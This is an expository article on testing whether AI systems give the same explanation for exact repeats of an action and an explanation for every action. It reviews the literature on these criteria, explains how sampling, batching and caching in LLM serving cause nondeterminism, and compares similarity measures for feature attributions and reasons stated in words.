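# Checking that AI explanations are reliable: same action, same explanation, and an explanation for every action

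## What the two requirements ask, and where they come from

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. An explanation is a statement or record offered as the reason for one output or action. Researchers have proposed many requirements for a good explanation, such as brevity, agreement with expert opinion and truth about the system's inner workings. Two of the simplest have received little attention: a system should give the same explanation whenever it repeats an action, and every action should have an explanation.

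Suppose a bank uses a model that approves or refuses loan applications and lists the factors that counted most in each decision. The model refuses one applicant and lists her existing debts first. Bank staff then make an exact repeat by running the system again with the same input, version, settings and stored state. The model refuses her again, but now lists her short time at her current address first. She could pay off a debt but can do little about the address, and the bank cannot tell her which of the two to worry about. Repeat consistency is the degree to which repeats of one action receive the same explanation, and in this case it is poor.

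Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent (a language model with access to the order database and the payment system) grant or refuse refunds and state a reason. In one week the agent decides 1,000 requests, and the shop finds a reason on 940 of them. The agent's explanation coverage, the share of in-scope actions that have an explanation attached, is 94%. In-scope actions are the kinds of action that must be explained under the requirement. The agent also looks up orders and greets customers, and the shop may well decide that those actions don't need a reason.

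### Kinds of explanation

The rule trace is the oldest kind of explanation. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reached conclusions by applying hand-written if-then rules, so they could explain a conclusion by printing the rules they had applied. For example, a loan system would print "debt exceeds 40% of income, therefore refuse".

Models that learn from data usually have no such rules to print. A feature attribution instead assigns each input feature a number for its share in the output, such as −0.4 for debt, −0.1 for time at the address and +0.2 for income. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for computing feature attributions.

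A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan that the bank would have granted if the applicant's income had been 10,000 higher. A refusal often has several counterfactuals, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, so the explanation method has to choose among them.

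A self-explanation is the reason a language model gives in words for its own answer or action, as when the refund agent writes that the return window had closed. The model produces that sentence the same way it produces any other text. There is little research on testing such explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the published measures of explanation quality into 41 groups and found that researchers had applied only two of these groups to explanations in natural language.

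Language models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they write as they work toward an answer or action. The refund agent's trace might cover the order date, the shop's policy and the customer's photographs before the agent refuses the refund. The trace can serve as an explanation if somebody saves it.

### One explanation per action, and no action left out

Dembinsky and colleagues describe explaining as a mathematical function that takes the thing to be explained and returns the explaining information. The two requirements come from the definition of a function, which must return something for everything in its domain and only one thing for each.

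Let *e*ᵢ(*a*) be the explanation the system gives for action *a* on run *i*, or blank if it gives none. Repeat consistency holds in full if *e*ᵢ(*a*) = *e*ⱼ(*a*) whenever runs *i* and *j* are exact repeats and both explanations exist. Coverage holds in full if *e*ᵢ(*a*) is never blank for an in-scope action. When both hold, the explanation doesn't depend on the run number, so *e*(*a*) is a function on all in-scope actions. To avoid counting one fault twice, a missing explanation lowers only the coverage score.

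On this definition a system can meet either requirement without the other, as the following invented cases show.

| Repeat consistency | Explanation coverage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | The loan model applies fixed scoring rules and prints the same factors on every run, for every application. |
| Met | Not met | The loan model prints the same factors on every run, but a fraud filter refuses some applicants before scoring and prints nothing. |
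| Not met | Met | The refund agent gives a reason for every decision, but on a repeat "the return window has closed" becomes "the item shows signs of use". |
| Not met | Not met | The refund agent gives a reason only to customers who ask for one, and the reason changes between runs. |

A system can also meet each requirement trivially. One that explains nothing is perfectly consistent, because it never gives two explanations that could differ. A refund agent that attaches "decided under our refund policy" to every case meets both requirements, since the definition allows different actions to share one explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly note that a method that names the same concept for every input may be as consistent as possible but is still unlikely to be correct. Neither requirement, then, measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced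 the action.

### Where repeat consistency comes from

The idea is older than the current interest in explainable AI. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) argued that trained neural networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation, and surveyed methods for extracting if-then rules from them. They proposed judging the extracted rules on four qualities, including consistency. According to *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), they called rules consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify test examples the same way.

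Dembinsky and colleagues paraphrase this as equivalent results under repetition, which makes the 1995 criterion sound closer to the modern one than it is. Andrews and colleagues compared networks from separate training sessions, whereas an exact repeat runs the same system again. They also compared the classifications the rules produce, not the rules themselves. Suppose one session yields "refuse if debt exceeds 40% of income", another yields "refuse if the applicant has missed a payment", and exactly the same people in the bank's test data meet each condition. The rules are consistent by the 1995 definition, but an applicant who received first one and then the other would hardly consider them consistent.

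The review by Nauta and colleagues states the criterion in its present form, "Identical inputs should have identical explanations". They listed twelve properties of a good explanation and sorted the evaluation methods in 361 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 by the property each method tests. For consistency, they found only one quantitative method, used in two papers. By their description, neither paper repeated an explanation under identical conditions. One compared importance scores across models with different random starting points. The other varied the reference input, such as a plain black image, that a method related to SHAP uses as its baseline for measuring importance.

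Nauta and colleagues say this is because determinism is usually a design choice, which authors discuss in words, if at all. That is reasonable for a method with no random step, but it fits the refund agent badly. A language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so its stated reason can change from one run to the next without anyone having designed it to.

The 2025 review is larger, covering 362 publications, and includes both requirements among its seven criteria. On consistency, Dembinsky and colleagues remark that "few authors explicitly consider this desideratum", and their own count supports this. Of the 41 groups of measures, 18 directly address whether the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, while two address consistency and two address coverage. One of the consistency groups tests how much explanations change when the method's settings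 change, so it is not an exact repeat either. In the other, which has eleven publications, researchers explain the same input and model several times and either count the identical results or compute how similar the results are. DFKI, the German research centre where the review originated, adds in its online catalogue of the measures that only nondeterministic methods need this test.

Several earlier authors, including Nauta and colleagues, wanted two different models with the same outputs to receive the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues also dropped this requirement. Two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, and requiring their explanations to match would then penalise truthful ones. Without the requirement, consistency describes how a single system behaves across repeated runs, so a bank can test it on the model it uses.

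### Where coverage comes from

Coverage also has a precedent in work on extracted rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) lists "completeness" among the qualities of a rule set and defines it as the share of input examples that the rules cover. If no rule applies to an applicant, the rule set cannot explain her refusal. Completeness measures coverage but does not require anyone to provide explanations.

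The requirement to explain every action appears in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft in August 2020 and invited comments until October. The first principle, as reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, was "Systems deliver accompanying evidence or reason(s) for all outputs." NIST's announcement gave the example of a loan applicant, who might want to know why the bank had turned her down or, if it had approved her, how to keep her good credit rating. On that view, both refusals and approvals need explanations.

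"All outputs" means full coverage, which met some resistance. Biometric Update's *the duties and rights of business ai* called it untenable to ask a person or organisation for the reason behind every decision, but accepted that AI systems might supply explanations on demand to anyone with sufficient need.

The final text, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), is weaker. It drops the word "all" and says that a system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons "for outputs and/or processes". "Contains" allows reasons to stay in the system until someone looks for them, which is close to the on-demand arrangement. "And/or processes" matters more, because Phillips and colleagues define a process as the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, including its documentation. On a literal reading, a bank could satisfy the principle by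 documenting how its loan model works, without ever explaining a single refusal. Phillips and colleagues add that not all AI systems may need explanations, and that the principles apply only to systems intended or required to be explainable.

The final 2021 version defines "output" more broadly than the draft. The draft defined it as the result of a query to an AI system, which suits the loan model but is an awkward fit for an agent that moves money. The final version defines it as either an outcome or an action that a system takes while performing a task, which clearly includes a refund.

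Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the principle by itself is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". They cover intelligibility and correctness in separate principles, so the agent with its one stock sentence about refund policy would comply with this one.

How much coverage matters depends on who is using the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues rank it near the bottom of their seven criteria, as a bonus that makes a method more widely applicable, though they concede that the weights may change with the use. Their ranking makes sense for a researcher choosing an algorithm, but much less for a bank, which owes reasons to the people it refuses, in some places by law, and fails each person whose refusal it can't explain.

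### Writing the requirements so that someone can test them

Software engineers treat explainability as a requirement to write down before building a system, but neither consistency nor coverage appears in testable form in their recent lists. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) draws nine general requirements from earlier work, including correctness, timing and fit to the audience. The closest to coverage is that the system must have the means to produce an explanation, so a refund agent that can explain itself but does so in only one case out of ten would meet it. Consistency appears only as an attribute of how the information is presented.

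Leue and colleagues also build correctness into the definition, so that only provably correct information counts as an explanation. They have good reason to exclude false explanations, but under their definition an auditor could not work out the refund agent's coverage without first proving every stated reason true. That would take a provably correct model of the language model that drives the agent. If an explanation is instead defined as a statement offered as the reason, the auditor can count explanations now and investigate their truth separately.

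*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical guideline for wording explainability requirements, based on a literature review, three interviews with developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. Three of its ten properties apply directly to the two requirements here. A requirement should be verifiable, with measurable criteria such as counts, percentages or times. It should be complete, naming the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. It should also deal with only one thing. Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness, although the practitioners rated it highly, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement meets the real need.

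One poor requirement, which an engineer wrote with the help of a language model, said that a mathematics app should provide explanations to make its interface "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the interface were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check the result. The 18 developers who assessed the requirements gave it the lowest median rating for how much it would help them build the feature. The samples are small, but the wording alone shows that the requirement is too vague.

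Under this guideline, the shop would need two separate sentences for its agent. For coverage, it might write, "When the refund agent grants or refuses a refund, it stores a written reason under the order number, so that 100% of each month's refund decisions have one." For repeat consistency, it might write, "When a tester runs a stored refund case 20 times as exact repeats, the agent gives the same reason for the same decision in at least 19 of them." These figures are only examples. Defining "same" is harder, because the tester still needs a rule for whether "the return window has closed" and "you sent this back too late" are one reason or two.

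## What counts as the same action

Before comparing two explanations, a tester has to establish that the system gave them for the same action. "Same action" can mean at least three things. It can mean an exact repeat, where the tester runs one case again with nothing changed. It can mean a like case, which is a different case that matches the first in every relevant respect and ends in the same decision. Most loosely, it can mean any action of the same type, so every refusal would count as a repeat of every other refusal.

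The requirement to give the same explanation for the same action is wrong if "same action" means only the same general type of action. A self-driving car might brake for a pedestrian and, a minute later, for a red light. Both actions are braking, but a single explanation would be false for at least one of them. A bank might also refuse one applicant because of her debts and another because he has missed payments. If the bank had to explain all refusals alike, it could comply only by using a stock sentence vague enough to fit every refused applicant.

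Requiring the same explanation for similar cases is a more sensible standard, but testers must first decide which differences are relevant. Suppose a bank's model refuses two applicants who have the same income, debts and payment record, and differ only in their first names. Most people would expect the same explanation for both refusals because they already believe that first names are irrelevant. Now suppose the applicants differ only in postcode, which the bank also thinks is irrelevant but the model has learned to use. Truthful explanations of the two refusals will then differ. A tester who assumed that postcodes don't matter would wrongly record a fault in the explanations instead of discovering that the model uses postcodes.

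Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, suggest using the system's own explanation to decide which differences between cases matter. They measure the distance between cases *X* and *Y* as Σ *w*(*X* − *Y*)², summed over the features, where the weight *w* is the importance that the explanation gives each feature. Large differences in unimportant features then count for little. This makes the test circular, because it relies on the explanation it is checking. If the explanation wrongly gives postcode a weight of zero, applicants who differ only in postcode have a distance of zero, and the test misses the error.

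An exact repeat avoids the problem of deciding which changes are relevant, because nothing in the case has changed. Repeat consistency therefore uses exact repeats. This makes it a narrow test, since it covers one case at a time. The agent may also make a different decision when a case is run again. If the refund agent refuses a request and then grants it on the repeat, it has taken two different actions, and its reasons ought to differ. The tester should leave that pair out of the consistency score but report the changed decision separately, because an agent that reversed half its decisions could still get a perfect score.

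### Honegger's three axioms

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) sets out three axioms for feature attributions. The axioms cover both exact repeats and comparisons between cases. In the table, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the features of two cases, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are the lists of importances that explain them, and *d* is a distance.

| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
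| Identity | Identical cases have identical explanations. | *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 0 ⇒ *d*(*ε*₁, *ε*₂) = 0 |
| Separability | Different cases have different explanations. | *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≠ 0 ⇒ *d*(*ε*₁, *ε*₂) > 0 |
| Stability | Similar cases have similar explanations. | *ρ* > 0, where *ρ* is a rank correlation between the two kinds of distance |

Identity requires that exact repeats of an action get identical explanations. Honegger argues, much as in the case of the refused loan applicant, that a user who gets two different explanations for one output can't tell what produced it. Honegger's further claim that a method with a random element cannot be accurate goes too far, because a method that estimates importances by random sampling may come close to the right values every time without ever giving the same values twice.

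The argument for separability starts with predictions that differ. If a model prices one house at 500,000 and another at 450,000, the houses must differ somewhere, and the explanations should reflect that difference. Honegger extends this to two different houses that both cost 400,000, arguing that their features must have contributed in different amounts. Separability is stricter than the converse condition because it forbids two different cases from sharing an explanation even when they receive the same action.

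Stability means that a small change in a case should change its explanation only slightly. To test this on house prices, Honegger takes one house, ranks all the others by how much they differ from it, and ranks them again by how much their explanations differ from that house's. The two rankings should agree at least weakly, giving a positive rank correlation (*ρ*). Values closer to 1 are better.

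For models that sort cases into classes, Honegger replaces the ranking with clusters, and all cases with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster. In the thesis's example, the explanations for all transactions that the model labels as fraud should fall into one "fraud explanation cluster". This comes close to treating all acts of one type as the same action. If the explanations for a bank's refusals fell into two clear groups, one about debt and one about missed payments, they would score worse on this test, even though both groups might accurately give the reasons for the refusals.

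Honegger acknowledges an exception to separability. Suppose two card transactions differ only in the weather, which has no bearing on fraud and no effect on the model's output. They should still have the same explanation. Honegger excludes irrelevant features like this by assuming that the model has no more degrees of freedom than its task requires. Few working models will meet that assumption, and checking it still requires deciding which features are relevant.

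Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make the objection more general. Different cases may credibly share an explanation, so they offer a weaker, probabilistic condition:

Pr(explanations nearly the same | cases clearly different) < *λ*

The value of *λ* depends on the context, as do the meanings of "nearly" and "clearly". Schuster and Boge expect shared explanations to be rare, which is plausible for long lists of numbers but much less so for reasons in words. If thousands of customers send goods back too late, "the return window has closed" is the right reason for all of them. For the refund agent, *λ* would therefore have to be so large that the condition ruled out very little.

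### When explanations seem to contradict each other over time

A customer or an auditor rarely sees an exact repeat, but over months they see some decisions and reasons that seem to clash. Dix and colleagues classify these clashes by whether the model changed in between and whether the conflict involves a decision or only the reasoning. The examples below apply their types to the refund agent.

| Model | What conflicts | Example |
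|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A decision and an explanation from another case | The agent refuses a refund because the box was open, then refunds another open item. |
| Unchanged | Two explanations for decisions that agree | The agent refuses two late returns in open boxes, and cites the date for one and the box for the other. |
| Changed | Two decisions on the same case | After an update, the agent grants a refund that it had refused. |
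| Changed | Two explanations for the same decision on the same case | After an update, the agent still refuses, but cites the box instead of the date. |

Any of these can be justified. The second open item may have been faulty, for instance, in which case the earlier explanation was true of its own case but was not a general rule. Or the model may generalise poorly, or the explanation method may have produced a different answer by chance. Dix and colleagues point out that explanations of two inputs conflict only if the inputs are close enough, so the rows for an unchanged model depend on the same judgement of relevance as like cases do. Neither row covers an exact repeat, in which an unchanged model explains the same input twice. Dix and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

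They also describe ways to prevent or soften such clashes. A system can acknowledge that it gave a different reason before and explain what has changed. More drastically, it can store each explanation as a rule and apply that rule, instead of the model, to every sufficiently similar later case. This prevents contradictions among the cases each rule covers, but the explanation then determines the decision, so an early mistake would be repeated in every similar case.

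### Random choice of words

A loan model that computes its score by fixed arithmetic is easy to rerun, although SHAP and LIME can add randomness. The refund agent is much harder to rerun, and the first obstacle is how a language model generates text.

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities:

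*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more widely as it rises. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an invented refund request with four possible next steps. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The same message therefore leads to an escalation in about one run in five, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that step.

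The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats the same sequence if it starts from the same seed. A tester who controls the seed can in principle repeat the whole text. But Honegger counts a method as failing the identity axiom if it needs a fixed seed, and that is right for the refund agent because customers don't choose seeds. If the shop doesn't fix the seed in daily use, a test under "the same settings" doesn't fix it either.

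Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much sampling affects short answers. They asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and counted it as consistent if it chose the same letter at least nine times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. Three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3. Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions at 0.3 but only 11% at 1.0.

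The average score did not reveal this instability. At 0.3, Llama-3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across the ten rounds, even though its answers to nearly half of the individual questions kept changing. Those answers were single letters. A written reason can vary in many more places, so its exact wording will repeat less often.

### Temperature zero and shared servers

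Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time, which removes the random draw. The output still often differs between runs because the scores can change slightly.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

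The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, servers group requests from different users into batches and process them together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the routines that run on graphics chips adjust their order of addition to suit the size of the batch. The same refund request may therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

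Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated this effect by running the same text through a small model alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the top-scoring token changed 62 times, or 0.19%, and always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone twice produced no changes, so the batch caused them.

The number format had a large effect. In a separate comparison over the same number of steps, there were no changes with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16 and 320 with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. Text length also had an effect, but an erratic one. At 512 tokens, one model's scores were identical at every batch size tested, while at 384 tokens they were identical in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. Someone who tested only the longer text would wrongly conclude that the system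 didn't have the problem.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of changing, an 80-token reason has about a 55% chance of containing at least one change. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in shifting batches. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first difference the two texts matched at almost no positions. A reason stated at the end of a long reasoning trace is especially vulnerable, since any earlier change can affect it.

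Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead of the text. They ran each configuration 50 times, using four models and four kinds of chip, with test questions processed in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This is because, when scores are converted to probabilities, a small change in score matters only if several tokens have similar scores. The refund agent is therefore most likely to change its reason when two reasons were nearly tied, though a near-tie may also be between two synonyms.

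Fu and colleagues found more variation across repeated runs when batches were larger. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead measured the difference between running an input alone and running it in a batch, and found that this difference barely depended on batch size between 2 and 64. The safe course for a tester is to record the batch size and not assume that a small batch is harmless.

### Cached computation

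Even a request that runs alone on the server may not give the same result twice. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so servers save the intermediate results for the part they have already processed and reuse them. This is called prefix caching, and it is on by default in most serving programs. Reusing saved results can change the order of the additions, as batching does.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that ran 80 multi-step tool-using tasks in ten combinations of model, number format and serving program, all at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. With caching off, every task repeated exactly in all ten combinations, down to the probability of each token, but with caching on, between 8.8% and 77.5% of the tasks changed when the whole set ran again.

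Most of that variation came from past conversations that llama.cpp, one of the two serving programs, keeps in a second cache in memory. In a controlled comparison, 31 of the 80 tasks changed between runs with that cache at its default setting, and one changed with it disabled. When the experimenters restored the cache to a known state before each run, the results repeated exactly. The server was therefore deterministic, but its output depended on what it had processed before, which the request does not record. An exact repeat requires the cache to match, along with the rest of the stored state.

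*Same Request, Different Answer* counted a single different token as a change, so these percentages are upper limits on how often an agent's stated reason would change in meaning, which the paper did not measure. The models were also small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran on one consumer graphics card. On a set of school mathematics problems, caching changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 comparisons. It made 13 answers correct and 7 incorrect, which is no detectable change in overall accuracy.

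### Changed versions and changed surroundings

If a shop rents its model from a provider, the provider can also update the model or the serving software without notice. Hydari and Iqbal list such updates as a source of variation but do not measure their effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* gives some idea of how large it could be. The experimenters converted a model's compressed 4-bit weights to a 16-bit format, a change a provider could make without renaming the model. The conversion left the weights' values almost untouched but changed the arithmetic performed on them. With caching off, 62 of the 80 tasks came out differently.

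The agent's situation also changes. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as its goal, the conversation so far, its memory and retrieved documents, its available tools, and the surrounding environment, such as the order database and the clock. The customer's message is only a small part of this state. Suppose the agent grants a refund on Monday and a tester submits the same message on Tuesday. The database shows that the shop has already paid the refund, so the agent refuses and gives that as its reason. By Wednesday the return window may have closed too, which gives the agent another reason to refuse. Each reason is correct, and no run exactly repeats another.

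Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) already warned in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* that AI systems would operate in environments that often change "in non-reproducible ways". A tester therefore has to replace the live environment with a copy, or play back the results that the tools returned the first time.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for batching is to process each request alone, but that wastes most of the chip's capacity. The main alternative is batch-invariant computation, which He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab proposed in 2025. It computes each token with the same order of addition, whatever else is in the batch. Gond and colleagues found that it reduced the throughput of SGLang, a widely used serving program, by 24% to 36%. It also slows requests that don't need repeatable output. When 11 requests ran together and only one needed repeatable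 output, the server's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Gond and colleagues propose verified speculation instead. The server writes a stretch of text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, which keeps the order of addition the same. It keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch and continues from there. Requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check. In the same test with 11 requests, the method reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed the check, it was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other, though the server recomputed up to 11% of the tokens. The evaluation used a single 8-billion-parameter model.

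This selectivity would suit the refund agent. The shop can replay a past decision exactly only if the original run was repeatable, so it can't wait for a complaint before switching the remedy on. It could use the remedy for every grant or refusal and leave it off for greetings.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead, with extra training that widens the gap between the two most likely tokens. The share of answers that changed when the model ran in a batch rather than alone fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, which is still too high for exact repeats, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the changes in their tests, but takes roughly twice the memory and computing time.

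Fixes for caching take less time. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, disabling llama.cpp's second store raised the average time per request by 5%, from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, and restarting the server to clear everything took 2.2 seconds. Turning off all reuse raised the average to 0.871 seconds per request. A tester can easily accept that delay for a few hundred cases, but a busy shop may not want it for every customer.

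### What to hold fixed, and what replay cannot restore

The list below combines Hydari and Iqbal's recommendations with the factors that changed results in the experiments. A tester should hold each item fixed between runs, or record it if that isn't possible.

| Part of the run | What to hold fixed or record |
|---|---|
| Input | The full text that reached the model, including instructions, retrieved policies and earlier messages |
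| Version | The model, the number format of its weights, the serving program and the agent's own software |
| Settings | Temperature, other limits on sampling, and the seed if the live system fixes one |
| Server | The type of chip, batch size, cache settings and number of cached tokens used for each request |
| Agent's state | Memory, available tools and permissions |
| Surroundings | Date and time, database records, and every tool call with its result |
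| Outcome | The decision, the stated reason, the reasoning trace, and any retries or blocked actions |

The version entry needs particular care because support for repeatable output varies between releases. Gond and colleagues list vLLM, another popular serving program, among those that have adopted batch-invariant computation, but version 0.11.0, which *Same Request, Different Answer* tested, had no such mode.

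Even a complete log contains results only for the tool calls that the agent made the first time. If the agent originally checked only the order but checks the customer's account on the replay, the log has no result for that call. The tester can invent a plausible one, but from that point the run is a simulation. The same happens if the agent asks the customer a question that it didn't ask originally.

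Whether other lost conditions can be recovered depends on who runs the model. A bank with its own server can reproduce the batch and the cache. A shop that rents its model usually can't see which other requests shared the batch or what the cache held, and once the provider withdraws a version, the shop can't run it again, whatever it has logged. It can still send the same case 20 times in a copy of its order system and compare the reasons. These are near-repeats, so the shop can't tell whether the sampling, the server or an update caused a difference, but any difference does show that customers with the same case could receive different reasons.

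## What counts as the same explanation

The strictest way to compare two explanations is to count them as the same only if they are identical. This works for a rule trace, which should print the same rules every time, but it is too strict for reasons given in words. If the refund agent writes "the return window has closed" on one run and "you sent this back too late" on the next, the customer learns the same thing from both, but the strict test would record a failure.

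A loose measure of similarity can miss a real change in meaning. "The return window has closed" and "the return window has not closed" contradict each other, but a measure of shared words gives them a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83, because they share five of their six distinct words.

### Comparing feature attributions

Feature attributions have the same problem, because two lists of numbers can be very close and still put different features first. Suppose SHAP explains the same loan refusal twice. Its values for debt, income, payment record and time at the address are (0.101, 0.100, 0.099, 0.098) on the first run and (0.098, 0.099, 0.100, 0.101) on the second. The table applies four common measures to these runs, where *φ* and *φ*′ are the two lists and *d* is the number of features.

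| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(*φ*ₘ − *φ*′ₘ)² | 0.0045 |
| Top-*k* Jaccard distance | 1 − (features in both top-*k* lists) / (features in either list) | 0.5 for *k* = 3 |
| Rank-biased overlap | (1 − *p*) Σ *p*ˡ⁻¹*A*ₗ + *p*ᵈ | 0.52 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 − 4*D* / (*d*(*d* − 1)) | −1 |

The two runs are almost the same by Euclidean distance, but the leading feature has changed from debt to time at the address. An applicant who is told only the main reason would hear a different one. The top-3 lists share two of the four features that appear in either list, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. This measure ignores order, so swapping first and third place would not change it.

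Rank-biased overlap does take order into account. *A*ₗ is the share of features that the first *l* places of both lists have in common, and *p* controls how quickly the weight falls further down the lists. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets *p* to 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.75 for the four features here. For a complete reversal, the four overlaps are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, and the result is 0.52. This looks high because two rankings of the same four features always overlap heavily by third place, which makes the number hard to interpret when there are few features.

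For Kendall's tau, *D* is the number of pairs of features that the two lists rank in opposite order. Here all six pairs are reversed, so tau is −1, its lowest possible value. Tau weights a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, so it is less suitable when the bank reports only the main reasons.

Some changes also don't show up in a ranking. If every value in (0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) halves, the Euclidean distance is 0.23, about fifty times that of the loan example, but the ranking stays the same. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute size, which also discards the sign. If debt went from −0.4 to +0.4, it would keep its rank even though it now counted in the applicant's favour. A tester should therefore check the signs as well as the ranks.

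### Comparing reasons in words

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*u*ₘ*v*ₘ / (√Σ*u*ₘ² × √Σ*v*ₘ²)

This comparison takes little compute because the model reads each text only once. But two texts on the same subject can make opposite claims. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared correct answers with copies that differed only in the key fact, and the average cosine similarity was still 0.91.

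Mutual entailment is a stricter measure, which requires each text to follow from the other. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another estimates the probability in each direction. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, combine the two probabilities like this:

*S*(*a*, *b*) = √(*P*(*a* ⇒ *b*) × *P*(*b* ⇒ *a*))

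Contradictory statements should score close to 0, however many words they share. However, the measure also penalises extra detail. "The return window closed on 3 May" implies that the window has closed, but not the reverse. If the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.05, the score is only 0.22. Hoche and colleagues found an average score of 0.29 for pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

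A language model can also act as the judge. Wullschleger and colleagues ask it whether each text entails the other and use the same formula. They get the probabilities from the model's scores for "yes" and "no" or have the model write a number. The judge can also read the shop's policy, which helps because "you sent this back too late" implies "the return window has closed" only if the shop has a time limit.

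### How far the text measures agree with people

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their ratings, and BLEU, which only counts shared words and phrases, had one of 0.74. Agreement with the ratings was mostly lower on real users' prompts than on questions about a short story. For one model's answers, the correlation for embeddings was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the real prompts.

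*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groupings of short answers with one person's grouping. On questions whose answers had more than one meaning, mutual entailment agreed with that person on 84% to 85% of pairs, while embeddings agreed on 66% to 82%, depending on the clustering method and its threshold. But when *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged, 8% clearly did not belong together.

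Wullschleger and colleagues tested the measures on radiologists' free-text descriptions of chest X-rays. The radiologists had also ticked findings on a fixed list, so the researchers knew their true level of agreement. Exact matching misestimated that agreement by 0.375 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best embedding model was off by 0.197, the best entailment model by 0.094 and the best language-model judge by 0.061. But the same judge was off by 0.344 when its probabilities came from its scores for "yes" and "no" instead of a number it wrote. A tester who switches to a judge therefore has to validate the specific set-up, including how the probabilities are obtained.

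*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to a repeat test. Two experts and a language-model judge each scored 100 sets of five responses on how well the responses in each set agreed in meaning. The judge's score matched the experts' agreed score exactly in 66% of sets and was within one point of it in 91%. The judge is therefore reliable enough to compare two versions of an agent over hundreds of cases, but not to decide whether the agent was inconsistent in one customer's case.

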